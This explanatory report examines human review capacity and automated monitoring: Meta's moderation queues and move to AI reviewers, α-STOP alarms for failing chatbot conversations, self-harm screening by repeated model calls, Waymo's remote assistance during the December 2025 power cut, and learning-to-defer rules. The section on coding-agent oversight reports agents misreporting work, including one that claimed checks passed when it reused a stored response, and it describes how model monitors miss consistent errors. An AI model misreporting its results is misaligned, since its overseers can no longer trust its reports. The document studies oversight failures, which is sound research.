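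If severity stays constant, it drops out of the rate of change that the queue rule uses, so combining the two formulas removes the protection for severe posts that few people see. Avadhanula and colleagues do not explain how Meta dealt with this problem.

The proof that the cµ rule is optimal does not apply to Facebook either. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, point out that the proof assumes steady arrivals, enough staff, and costs that are known when a job arrives, whereas Facebook learns a post's severity only from the review. They built a simulator of the queues instead. In one run, giving an office a second queue raised its reviewers' workload from 96.4% to 99.6% of their available hours, and the average time to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

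### Twelve days in August 2021

Meta tested the bandit against WPIE from 9 to 20 August 2021, in markets that included Australia, North America, and speakers of Indonesian, Turkish, German and Hindi. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 jobs under WPIE and 963,908 under the bandit. For a fixed reviewer capacity, the bandit achieved 13% more integrity value than WPIE, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 25.2%.

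The bandit was probably better, but the improvement could be trivial or very large. The interval is surprisingly wide for more than 2 million reviews, probably because a few viral posts contribute much of the total, so the result depends heavily on where they happen to fall.

Midway through, Meta removed the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets because of "world events" and left out their results. The dates and languages suggest that the event was the Taliban's capture of Kabul. Removing these markets may have been right for their users. But the bandit's main purpose was to adapt when violations change suddenly, and the results exclude the markets where such a change was most likely.

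Makhijani and colleagues warn that experiments on review queues are hard to isolate because the same reviewers can work on several queues, so a change in one affects others.

Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that matching the bandit with WPIE would take about 780,000 more hours of reviewing a year, or around 390 full-time jobs. That is only 2.6% of the hours that 15,000 full-time reviewers would work. Extra reviewers would be reading lower-ranked posts, so a 13% gain should take more than 13% extra time. The estimate therefore presumably covers only part of Meta's review work.

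### Harm that integrity value leaves out

Meta calculates the total from posts that reviewers have examined. If every risk model gives a post a score of 0, then (β + u)x is also 0, however large the bonus. The bandit therefore explores which models to trust, but it does not explore posts that none of them flags. Users can also send posts to review by reporting them, but people who seek out a certain kind of post have little reason to report it. A new form of abuse that is neither flagged nor reported could spread without lowering the integrity value.

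The calculation also treats each reviewer's decision as correct. Suppose reviewers regularly mistake a certain kind of satire for hate speech. The model that flags it then gets a higher multiplier, more of that satire reaches the queue, and each wrongful removal adds to the total, with popular posts adding more. Facebook had a separate tool for estimating how often reviewers confuse one category with another, but removing a harmless post does not reduce integrity value.

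View counts are also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. If someone publishes a woman's home address, whether her former partner sees it matters more than whether 10,000 strangers do.

### Checking with random samples of views

Companies often report the share of removed content that software found before any user complained. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) puts this share at over 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing it. Because the rate excludes posts that nobody finds, it "doesn't tell us what we are missing", as Meta acknowledges in the same article.

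Meta measures prevalence, the share of all views that were of violating content. Staff sample views, including views of posts that nothing flagged, and label the posts by hand. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one.

The samples have to be large because violations are rare. In Meta's example, nudity appears in 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views. To estimate that range from a simple random sample, reviewers would have to label about 730,000 views. For some violations, Meta therefore samples more heavily from views where the violation is more likely. For the rarest, it publishes only an upper limit on how common they are. If reviewers found no terrorist propaganda in 7,500 random views, they could say with 95% confidence that it made up less than 0.04% of views.

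Prevalence addresses the first gap in integrity value but not the third, because it too counts views. It also excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram.

Meta measures wrongful removals with a separate sample, drawn from the posts it has taken down. Reviewers label these posts again to estimate how many broke the rules, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results, with more than 90% of removals correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

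Both samples still depend on the people who label them. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. A change in labelling alone can therefore raise an estimate by about half. Meta may ask two people to label a view and a third to settle disagreements, which removes careless errors but not a misunderstanding that all three share.

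Pinterest uses a language model to label samples of its posts (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Each day Pinterest selects posts with probabilities that rise with their views and risk scores, then applies inverse-probability weighting, as in the tax audits. Using risk scores as well as views put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as using views alone.

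The model's false alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of views are of violating posts, and the model catches 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of harmless views. It will report a prevalence of 0.19%, and about half of the violations it counts will be false. If analysts know both error rates, they can recover the true figure:

(0.19% − 0.10%) / (0.90 − 0.001) ≈ 0.10%

Pinterest estimates those rates by having people review a random subset of the same daily sample. Convenient test cases could give the wrong rates, because the model may make more mistakes on the widely viewed or risky posts that dominate the estimate.

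### Language models replace reviewers

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. These contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

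Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) requires a model to consistently outperform existing methods in all tests, including comparisons with the company's most experienced reviewers, before Meta makes the switch. Meta also promises continuous checks after deployment, but the plan gives no sample sizes and no error rate at which Meta would withdraw a model.

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by June language models had replaced half of all requests for human review. For some types of content, Meta expected them to handle 90% of tasks by the end of the year. In internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. Some staff objected that the rollout was too fast and that Meta did not measure performance well enough, but the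 company denied this.

Meta trained the models partly on human decisions about appeals. Most appeals concern posts that Meta has removed, so these labels provide little information about violating posts that it wrongly leaves up.

An average improvement of 13% can also hide a decline for some users. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of cases in every language, while a model makes mistakes in 8% of cases in the languages that account for four-fifths of posts and 11.5% in the remaining languages. The model's overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers', but speakers of the remaining languages face 15% more mistakes than they did with human reviewers.

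Meta employees described something like this to the Guardian in November 2026. They said that the systems misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get a wrong decision reversed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta answered with the 13% and 10% figures. The company has not explained what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026).

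The published figures for the first half of 2026 do not show an overall decline. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the share of correct removals as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, a clear improvement for Instagram. It also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

That reduction is hard to interpret, because Meta had said in March that it would also use AI to measure prevalence in its next reports. If similar models remove posts and label the samples used to measure prevalence, they may overlook the same violations in both tasks, and prevalence will seem to fall. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. Meta could check for the problem by having people and models label the same sample.

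The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, welcomed the March plan with reservations. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the new models could reduce wrongful removals, serve neglected languages better and spare people from reading the worst material. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language. They want regular audits based on actual performance, independent oversight, and published test results for different cultures and conflict zones. Infobae reports that in June the board asked for human review of difficult appeals over disabled accounts.

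### How many people it takes to check a model

Auditing a model reviewer takes far fewer people than replacing it with human reviewers. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes a two-stage design in which a language model rates every item and people rate a random subset to correct the model's ratings, much as in the monitoring method of Zhang and colleagues. In both methods, a poor model saves less human work but does not bias the estimate.

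Let n* be the number of human ratings that a study would need without a model, and N the number of items the model rates. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Rearranging Kim's equation gives the number of human ratings still needed:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

For a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings, the results are:

| R² | Human ratings with 400 model ratings | Human ratings with 2,000 model ratings | Minimum, however many model ratings |
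|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The minimum is n*(1 − R²). Beyond a certain point, running the model on more items barely reduces the human work. Reducing it further requires a better model or accepting a less precise estimate.

Suppose Meta wants to estimate the share of wrongful removals to within one percentage point, and the true share is 9%. A simple random sample would need about 3,150 human labels. If the model that removed the posts rated them again, it would presumably label nearly all of them violations. Ratings that hardly vary cannot predict which removals a person would reverse, so R² would be close to 0 and the audit would still need about 3,150 labels. A different model could help, as could the first model's confidence scores if they are lower for the removals that people would reverse.

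The number of labels needed, 3,150, does not grow with the number of removals. At two minutes each, the labels would take 105 hours. Separate estimates for 20 languages would take 2,100 hours, which is very little for a company whose reviewers once handled 2 million items a day. However, an audit corrects only the mistakes in its sample. People are also needed to restore other wrongly removed posts, and that work grows with the number of removals and appeals.

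Measuring missed violations takes more human labels. Even the model in the Pinterest example, which catches 90% of violations and flags 0.1% of harmless views, has an R² of only about 0.43 when 0.1% of views are of violating posts. Under uniform random review, it could therefore save at most 43% of the human labels. Reviewing a larger share of the posts it flags would save more.

Kim also varies the rate of human review between groups of items. In an example with two groups of 500 items, the model predicts human ratings well in one (R² = 0.8) and badly in the other (R² = 0.3). The smallest design that matches 200 human ratings uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. A single rate for both groups would need only slightly more, about 101, but a badly chosen split that is still valid needs 195. For Meta, the groups could be languages or types of violation.

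All these numbers depend on an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, the 65 human ratings in the table will give the precision of about 106 ratings, not 200. Meta would run that risk if it tested a model mainly in English and then used the result to plan audits in Burmese. Kim's design also treats human ratings as correct. If auditors mistake satire for hate speech, a model that rightly leaves the satire up will appear to miss violations.

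## Chatbot conversations: when an automated monitor should raise an alarm

A chatbot monitor has to judge a conversation that is still going on, whereas a content reviewer judges a finished post. If the monitor raises an alarm after three messages, a person has plenty of time to take over, but three messages seldom show how the conversation will end. An alarm at the last message can be very accurate but too late to help.

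Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, measured how late evidence of failure tends to come. They had three language models read failed conversations and rate how much each turn (one message or action) contributed to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns received a high rating, and the first of these came 59% to 84% of the way through on average. For customer-support chats the figure was 73%. In a chat of 53 turns, the median length, the first strong sign would come around turn 39, with 14 turns left. The signs would be harder for a live monitor to recognise, because the three models knew how each conversation had ended.

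### Learning from one label per conversation

Companies often record whether a chat solved the customer's problem, but seldom which turn went wrong. Baidya and colleagues therefore train their classifier on a single label for each conversation, success or failure. It works in five stages:

1. A small language model converts the conversation so far into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A first network predicts failure from this list and the time elapsed. In training, every partial conversation carries the final label, so even the opening greeting of a failed chat counts as an example of failure.
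3. A second network gives each turn a risk score and a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Training adjusts both until the weighted sum of the scores matches the conversation's label.
4. Those weights depend on the whole conversation, so a third network learns to estimate them from the turns so far.
5. A final network combines the first prediction, the ten largest products of weight and risk score, and the time elapsed into one probability of failure, p.

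Suppose a chat has four turns, with risk scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 and weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.10. The weighted sum is 0.765, and the third turn contributes 0.72 of it. The network learns to give such turns a high weight without anyone labelling them, because they are common in failed chats and rare in successful ones. Statisticians call this multiple instance learning.

On the support chats, with a simple alarm threshold, the first network alone reached at most 69.5% accuracy. The turn-by-turn evidence alone reached 89.0%, but its alarms came late. The combined probability reached 81.3% and balanced accuracy and timing better than either alone.

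### α-STOP: a policy for when to stop waiting

The simplest rule raises an alarm as soon as p passes a fixed threshold. α-STOP replaces that rule with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At each turn, the policy either waits or raises an alarm, which ends the monitoring. A conversation that finishes without an alarm counts as a predicted success. The policy's state contains p, the three inputs to p, the 1,024 numbers that describe the conversation, and α, which the operator sets between 0 and 1.

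The reward at each turn is

r = −[α · c + (1 − α)/T]

Here c is 1 if the monitoring ends at that turn with a wrong prediction, and 0 otherwise. T is a fixed length that about 90% of conversations do not exceed. A higher α penalizes mistakes more heavily relative to delay. If T is 100 and α is 0.8, waiting 40 turns adds a penalty of 0.08 and a mistake adds 0.8, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 10 percentage points. If α is 0.5 instead, waiting has to lower the chance by more than 40 points.

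The reward has two drawbacks for an operator. A missed failure carries the same penalty as a false alarm, so the operator cannot use α to make missing an emergency worse than interrupting a contented customer. The penalty for delay also builds up during successful conversations. If α is 0.4, correctly staying silent through a successful 100-turn conversation incurs a penalty of 0.60, while a false alarm on the first turn incurs only about 0.41. Low values of α therefore favor needless alarms in long conversations.

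The researchers first find the threshold on p that earns the most reward for each of 11 values of α, and train the policy to imitate those thresholds. They then improve the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries out actions and shifts the policy in small steps towards those that earned more than expected. The practice conversations are recordings that continue in the same way whatever the policy does, so it can learn when to stop waiting but not what happens after a person steps in.

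One trained policy covers the whole range of α, so an operator can change the balance without retraining. In the tests, raising α almost always delayed the average alarm.

### Accuracy, timing and cost

Baidya and colleagues tested α-STOP on three sets of dialogues and two sets of runs by AI agents, which carry out tasks step by step. They compared it with five alternatives. The table below covers three of them:

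- a fixed threshold on the same classifier's p;
- a language model that estimates the chance of failure at every turn, with a threshold on its answer;
- reinforcement learning without the classifier, which has to learn prediction and timing together.

They combine accuracy and timing in a score called hypervolume. For a single setting, it is the accuracy multiplied by the share of the conversation still to come when the alarm sounds. A monitor with 80% accuracy whose alarms come 30% of the way through on average scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For several settings, it is the total area they cover on a graph of accuracy against timing. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any setting, then the combined score.

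| Dataset | Share that fail | α-STOP | Fixed threshold | Language model | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,128 customer-support chats | 50% | 87.4%, 0.734 | 81.3%, 0.694 | 87.2%, 0.710 | 59.7%, 0.568 |
| 13,524 appointment bookings | 33% | 80.8%, 0.584 | 79.7%, 0.511 | 72.7%, 0.505 | 67.0%, 0.445 |
| 1,017 requests for a charity donation | 46% | 77.5%, 0.757 | 67.6%, 0.675 | 71.6%, 0.701 | 66.7%, 0.623 |
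| 4,725 agent runs using phone and web apps | 60% | 78.8%, 0.744 | 76.8%, 0.712 | 78.5%, 0.719 | 73.9%, 0.694 |
| 11,481 agent runs on simulated housework | 33% | 94.3%, 0.896 | 94.6%, 0.887 | 96.6%, 0.846 | 94.6%, 0.775 |

α-STOP had the best combined score on every dataset, but it beat the fixed threshold by only 1% to 14%. Part of that advantage came from its additional inputs. When the researchers gave the policy only p, the time elapsed and α, its score on the appointment bookings fell to 0.408, well below the threshold's 0.511. On the other four datasets this reduced version was at most 5% better than the threshold. A company that already has a good classifier could reasonably start with a threshold.

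Reinforcement learning without the classifier had the table's lowest combined score on every dataset. Its best accuracy on the appointment bookings was 67.0%, about what a monitor would achieve by never raising an alarm, since two-thirds of those dialogues succeed. The table omits two alternatives, ALERT* and FIRMBOUND, which are earlier methods that learn when to raise an alarm. They used the same classifier as α-STOP but scored below the fixed threshold on every dataset.

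The language-model column shows whichever of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did best in validation. These models were competitive on accuracy, but GPT-5.2 cost 1 to 3 cents and took 3 to 4 seconds per turn. α-STOP took about a tenth of a second or less. Monitoring a support chat of 53 turns would cost about $1.10 with GPT-5.2 and $0.0004 with α-STOP. A fixed threshold should cost about the same as α-STOP, because both need the same classifier. The version without a classifier is also cheap to run, but it needed a separate training run for each of 11 settings. Those runs took about 17 hours of processor time in total, compared with 0.3 hours for α-STOP.

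Accuracy on these datasets can mislead a company whose chats rarely fail. Suppose only 5% of chats fail, and α-STOP classifies 87.4% of both failures and successes correctly. In 1,000 chats, it would flag 44 of the 50 failures, along with 120 chats that were going well. The company would also need enough people free to answer the alarms, as robotaxi operators do.

The experiments tested the alarms but not any help that might follow. Live use would also change the labels available for retraining. If an employee answers an alarm and resolves the problem, the company will record the chat as a success, and a classifier retrained on those records would learn that the warning signs were harmless. To avoid this, the company could record each intervention and leave a small random share of low-stakes alarms unanswered. It could not leave an alarm unanswered where someone's life might be at risk.

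### Self-harm screening: asking the same model again

A monitor can collect more evidence about a single message by asking a language model the same question several times. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) uses a bandit to decide how many times to ask. The system labels a text "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate" in three stages, modelled on a front-line worker, a risk specialist and a legal reviewer. All three stages use Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions based on a clinical scale of suicide risk.

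Each stage treats the three labels as the bandit's options:

1. It calls the model once for each label still in contention and updates the share of those calls that returned that label.
2. It calculates a margin of error for each share, w = √(ln(12n²/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of calls made for that label and δ is the accepted risk of error.
3. It drops any label whose share plus margin is below the leading label's share minus margin.
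4. If one label remains, that label is the result. If the budget of calls runs out first, the result is "escalate".

A result of "escalate" sends the text to the next stage, and after the third stage to a clinician.

With these margins and a δ of 5%, even a model that gives the same answer every time needs 24 calls per label, or 72 in all, before the system can rule out the other two labels. This is why the system escalated every text when its budget was 50 calls.

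A bandit also wastes calls here. Bandits suit problems in which choosing one option reveals nothing about the others, but a model's answer of "safe" also shows that it did not answer "unsafe" or "escalate". If the system counted each answer towards all three labels, 24 calls would provide as much information as 72.

Karnam and Joshi compared the bandit with a single call and with majority votes, in which each stage makes three or five calls and takes the most common label. The first test used 161 chatbot responses related to suicide and self-harm. The error rows exclude responses that were sent to a person for review.

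| | One call | Vote of three | Vote of five | Bandit, budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| Safe responses labelled unsafe | 7 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 4 of 42 |
| Unsafe responses labelled safe | 32 of 113 | 33 of 114 | 32 of 114 | 32 of 113 |
| Responses sent to a person | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Model calls per response | 1 | about 3 | about 5 | almost 90 |

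The bandit produced four false positives, compared with seven for a single call. The paper emphasises this as a 40% reduction, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Compared with the vote of three, the bandit avoided one false positive, but it sent three more responses to a person and used roughly 13,500 more calls. In a second test, on 250 Reddit posts, the bandit wrongly flagged 45 safe posts and the vote of three wrongly flagged 46. On this evidence, the vote of three is the better choice.

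### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

More calls show more precisely which answer the model usually gives, but not whether that answer is right. Take three invented posts, all from people at serious risk:

| Post | Model answers "unsafe" | Model answers "safe" | Likely result with a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% of the time | 2% | Unsafe |
| B | 55% | 45% | Escalated |
| C | 2% | 98% | Safe |

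Only post B reaches a clinician. The system is as confident about post C as about post A, and a larger budget would only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

The test results fit this pattern. With a budget of 100, one label must lead by about 85 percentage points to win. A label won at one of the three stages for 155 of the 161 responses, so the model's answers must have been almost unanimous on nearly all of them. Yet 36 of those 155 labels differed from the dataset's, including those for the 32 unsafe responses that the system passed as safe.

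Karnam and Joshi prove that the system's errors grow only with the logarithm of the number of patients. But they count an answer as an error only if it differs from the model's own most frequent answer. In the Reddit test, the system missed the same 5 of 50 posts from a forum about suicide in every setting that produced any labels, whether it made one call or nearly 80. If that rate held, it would miss ten of 100 such posts, while logarithmic growth would mean slightly more than five.

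The researchers attribute many of the misses to poor labels. Some of the chatbot responses marked unsafe were appropriate refusals. Of the five Reddit posts, two denied any suicidal intent, one came from a person caring for someone else, and two expressed distress indirectly. Better labels might lower the measured miss rate, but a clinician might well want to see the indirect posts. Repeated calls cannot show whether the label or the model is wrong.

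Studies of questions with clearer right answers have found the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 GPT-4.1 answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check with Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36%. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. A detector based on disagreement between samples did about as well as chance or worse on these errors, although it worked well on errors that varied.

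Reasoning before answering does not remove the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models gave fewer wrong answers, but those wrong answers were more likely to match. For the smaller model on the science questions, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 65% to 77%.

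A second model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5's consistent errors. But different models also share misconceptions. Ding looked at 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and found that the models chose the same wrong option on ten.

A random audit can find errors even when models agree. The bandit labelled 70 of the 161 responses safe, but 32 of those were unsafe by the dataset's labels. A clinician who read ten of the 70 at random would find four or five unsafe responses on average. Real traffic contains far fewer unsafe messages. If 1% were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, a clinician would have to read about 320 messages labelled safe to find one that was unsafe. This is slow, but it can find errors that the same model would miss however many times it was called.

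### What a person needs to see after an alarm

When a short chat raises an alarm, a reviewer can read the whole exchange, but an AI agent that writes software or runs experiments leaves a much longer record. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied coding sessions in which users later objected to something the agent did, and the longest record was about the length of a long novel.

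For each session, the researchers wrote down what a reviewer would need: the decision in question, its effect, the choice that the user should confirm, and the smallest set of original records that supports the finding. Their examples show why a summary of results is not enough:

- An agent reported that all four checks of an outside service had passed. The log showed that the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service.
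- A new version of a classifier got 90 of 120 validation cases right, against 86 for the old one. But eight of its 80 additional training examples were altered copies of validation cases.
- A new threshold raised a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut the share of true cases it found from 100% to 33%. The user's plan did not specify which mattered more.

In the first two examples, the reviewer needs to see the log or know where the data came from to recognize that the reported result is misleading. In the third, both numbers are correct, and the reviewer needs to see them with a clear question about which one to prioritize. When the agent asked, the user chose accuracy.

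Sun and colleagues built a tool that prepares such evidence. Software without a language model groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, links related groups and keeps a reference to every original record. A language model then reads the organised material and picks out decisions for the user to check. The references let a reviewer check the model's account against what the agent did, because a model's summary alone could repeat the same confident error that triggered or prevented an alarm.

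A chatbot monitor could similarly show a support worker where to start reading by marking the turns that contributed most to α-STOP's estimate. Baidya and colleagues caution that these contributions reflect what the network learned, not necessarily what caused the failure.

Organising the evidence helped, but not enough for a reviewer to rely on the monitor. Across eight language models, the monitor cited at least one of the right records in 34–55% of sessions without organised evidence and in 37–61% with it. False alarms varied widely between models. With the organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 47 of the 50 sessions that needed the user's attention, but also 42 of the 50 that did not. GLM-5.3 flagged only 27 of the sessions that needed attention and 8 of those that did not.

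The researchers also examined the failures of three of the models on these sessions. In every case, the model had received the relevant records, so it had failed to interpret them correctly. A user who knows the purpose of the work might do better with the same records, but Sun and colleagues tested only language models as monitors.

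## Waymo's remote assistance in the San Francisco power cut

A system's request for human help is useful only if someone is free to answer it. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. A power cut there on 20 December 2025 led many of the taxis to request help from a small remote team at about the same time, and some of them waited in the road until they got an answer.

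### What the remote staff do

Waymo's cars steer and brake themselves. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a remote assistance agent, who might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), agents take requests from a shared pool, usually answering within seconds, and do not watch the cars continuously. The car can reject the advice, and in most cases it resolves the question before an agent replies.

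Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for about every 43 cars, although not every car would have been on the road, and some agents specialise in collisions and calls from the police. Waymo keeps the frequency of requests for help confidential, as do its competitors. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help.

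Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation first and waited for the reply before moving. A slow reply does little harm if the car can keep driving in the meantime, but a car that has to stand still blocks the road until the agent answers.

### From the first dark signals to the suspension

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. The timeline below combines two accounts that California's utilities regulator received. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), is also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

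| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo notices no significant problems for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more units. |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
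| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stopped Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to another fire. A Waymo car blocks one of the units. A dispatcher calls Waymo at 5:43 and is still on hold at 5:53. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars. |

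The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so the backlog caused fewer than 1,593.

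At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials described the ambulance delay and the two obstructed fire responses, and Waymo apologised. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times that afternoon and evening. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Stopped cars also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents. SFMTA believes the true number was higher, because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports.

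### Who or what was at fault

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, a concentrated burst of requests created a backlog. The explanation fits the events after 5 pm but not the car that firefighters had to move at 2:20. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response.

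Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that the industry has poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the software treats every car as independent. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a specialist at George Mason University, thought the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

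The city wants state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with local agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It released the number of stops three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still would not say how long cars had obstructed traffic or how many agents it had per car.

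### Six hundred cars and ten helpers

Waymo's figures for requests and answering times are missing here, so this example uses invented numbers to show how such a backlog can form. Suppose that 600 cars share ten helpers and each request takes one helper 30 seconds, so the team can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends an average of one request an hour, independently of the other cars. The team then receives an average of ten requests a minute, and more than 20 in only about one minute out of 600.

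Then the power fails, and every moving car reaches a signal that needs confirmation about once every ten minutes. The fleet now sends 60 requests a minute, three times what the team can answer. (The example ignores all other requests.)

| Minutes after the power fails | Cars stopped | Wait for a car that sends a request now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 157 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 253 | 13 minutes |
| 30 | 380 | 19 minutes |
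| Eventually | 400 | 20 minutes |

The queue stops growing at 400 because stopped cars send no new requests. By then only 200 cars are moving, and they send 20 requests a minute, exactly what the team can handle.

Doubling the team to 20 would still leave 200 cars stopped for five minutes each. Keeping up with the surge would take at least 30 helpers, who would be busy only a sixth of the time on a normal day. The average number of requests and its ordinary ups and downs therefore don't show how many helpers are needed when one cause affects every car.

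The blocked cars that Smith mentions make the wait longer. If a quarter of the answers go to cars that are stuck behind another robotaxi and have to send a new request later, the team frees only 15 cars a minute. The number of stopped cars then rises to 450 and the wait to 30 minutes.

Suspending the service does not clear the streets immediately. With 400 cars waiting, the team needs 20 minutes to answer them all even if no car sends another request, and cars returning to a depot may pass more dark signals. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended rides.

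### Why caution does not add up

Requesting confirmation is sensible for a single car, because it takes a few seconds and might prevent a collision. But each request also takes up the helpers' time. In the example, one more request delays every later car in the queue by three seconds. If 400 cars join behind it before the queue clears, the request adds 20 minutes of stopped time across the fleet, and the first car's calculation includes none of that time.

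The harm can also grow faster than the number of stopped cars. Other drivers can steer around one car at a junction, but several cars may block an ambulance. Stopping is a safe response to uncertainty only if few cars stop at once and they stop out of the way. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its trucks can pull off the road safely if nobody answers.

### Putting a price on delay

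Computer scientists use the term learning to defer for systems that decide, case by case, whether to act alone or pass the case to a person. Early versions charged a fixed price for each referral and assumed an immediate answer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, a paper later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, added a queue. Their example is a social network like Meta's, where software makes three linked decisions about each post:

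1. Classification: keep the post up or remove it for now.
2. Admission: send it to the human review queue or let the software's decision stand.
3. Scheduling: choose which waiting post a reviewer sees next.

If software decides everything, its mistakes stay uncorrected. If every post goes to reviewers who cannot keep up, the queue grows until most answers come too late to matter. The proposed rule, called BACID, admits a post if

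β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

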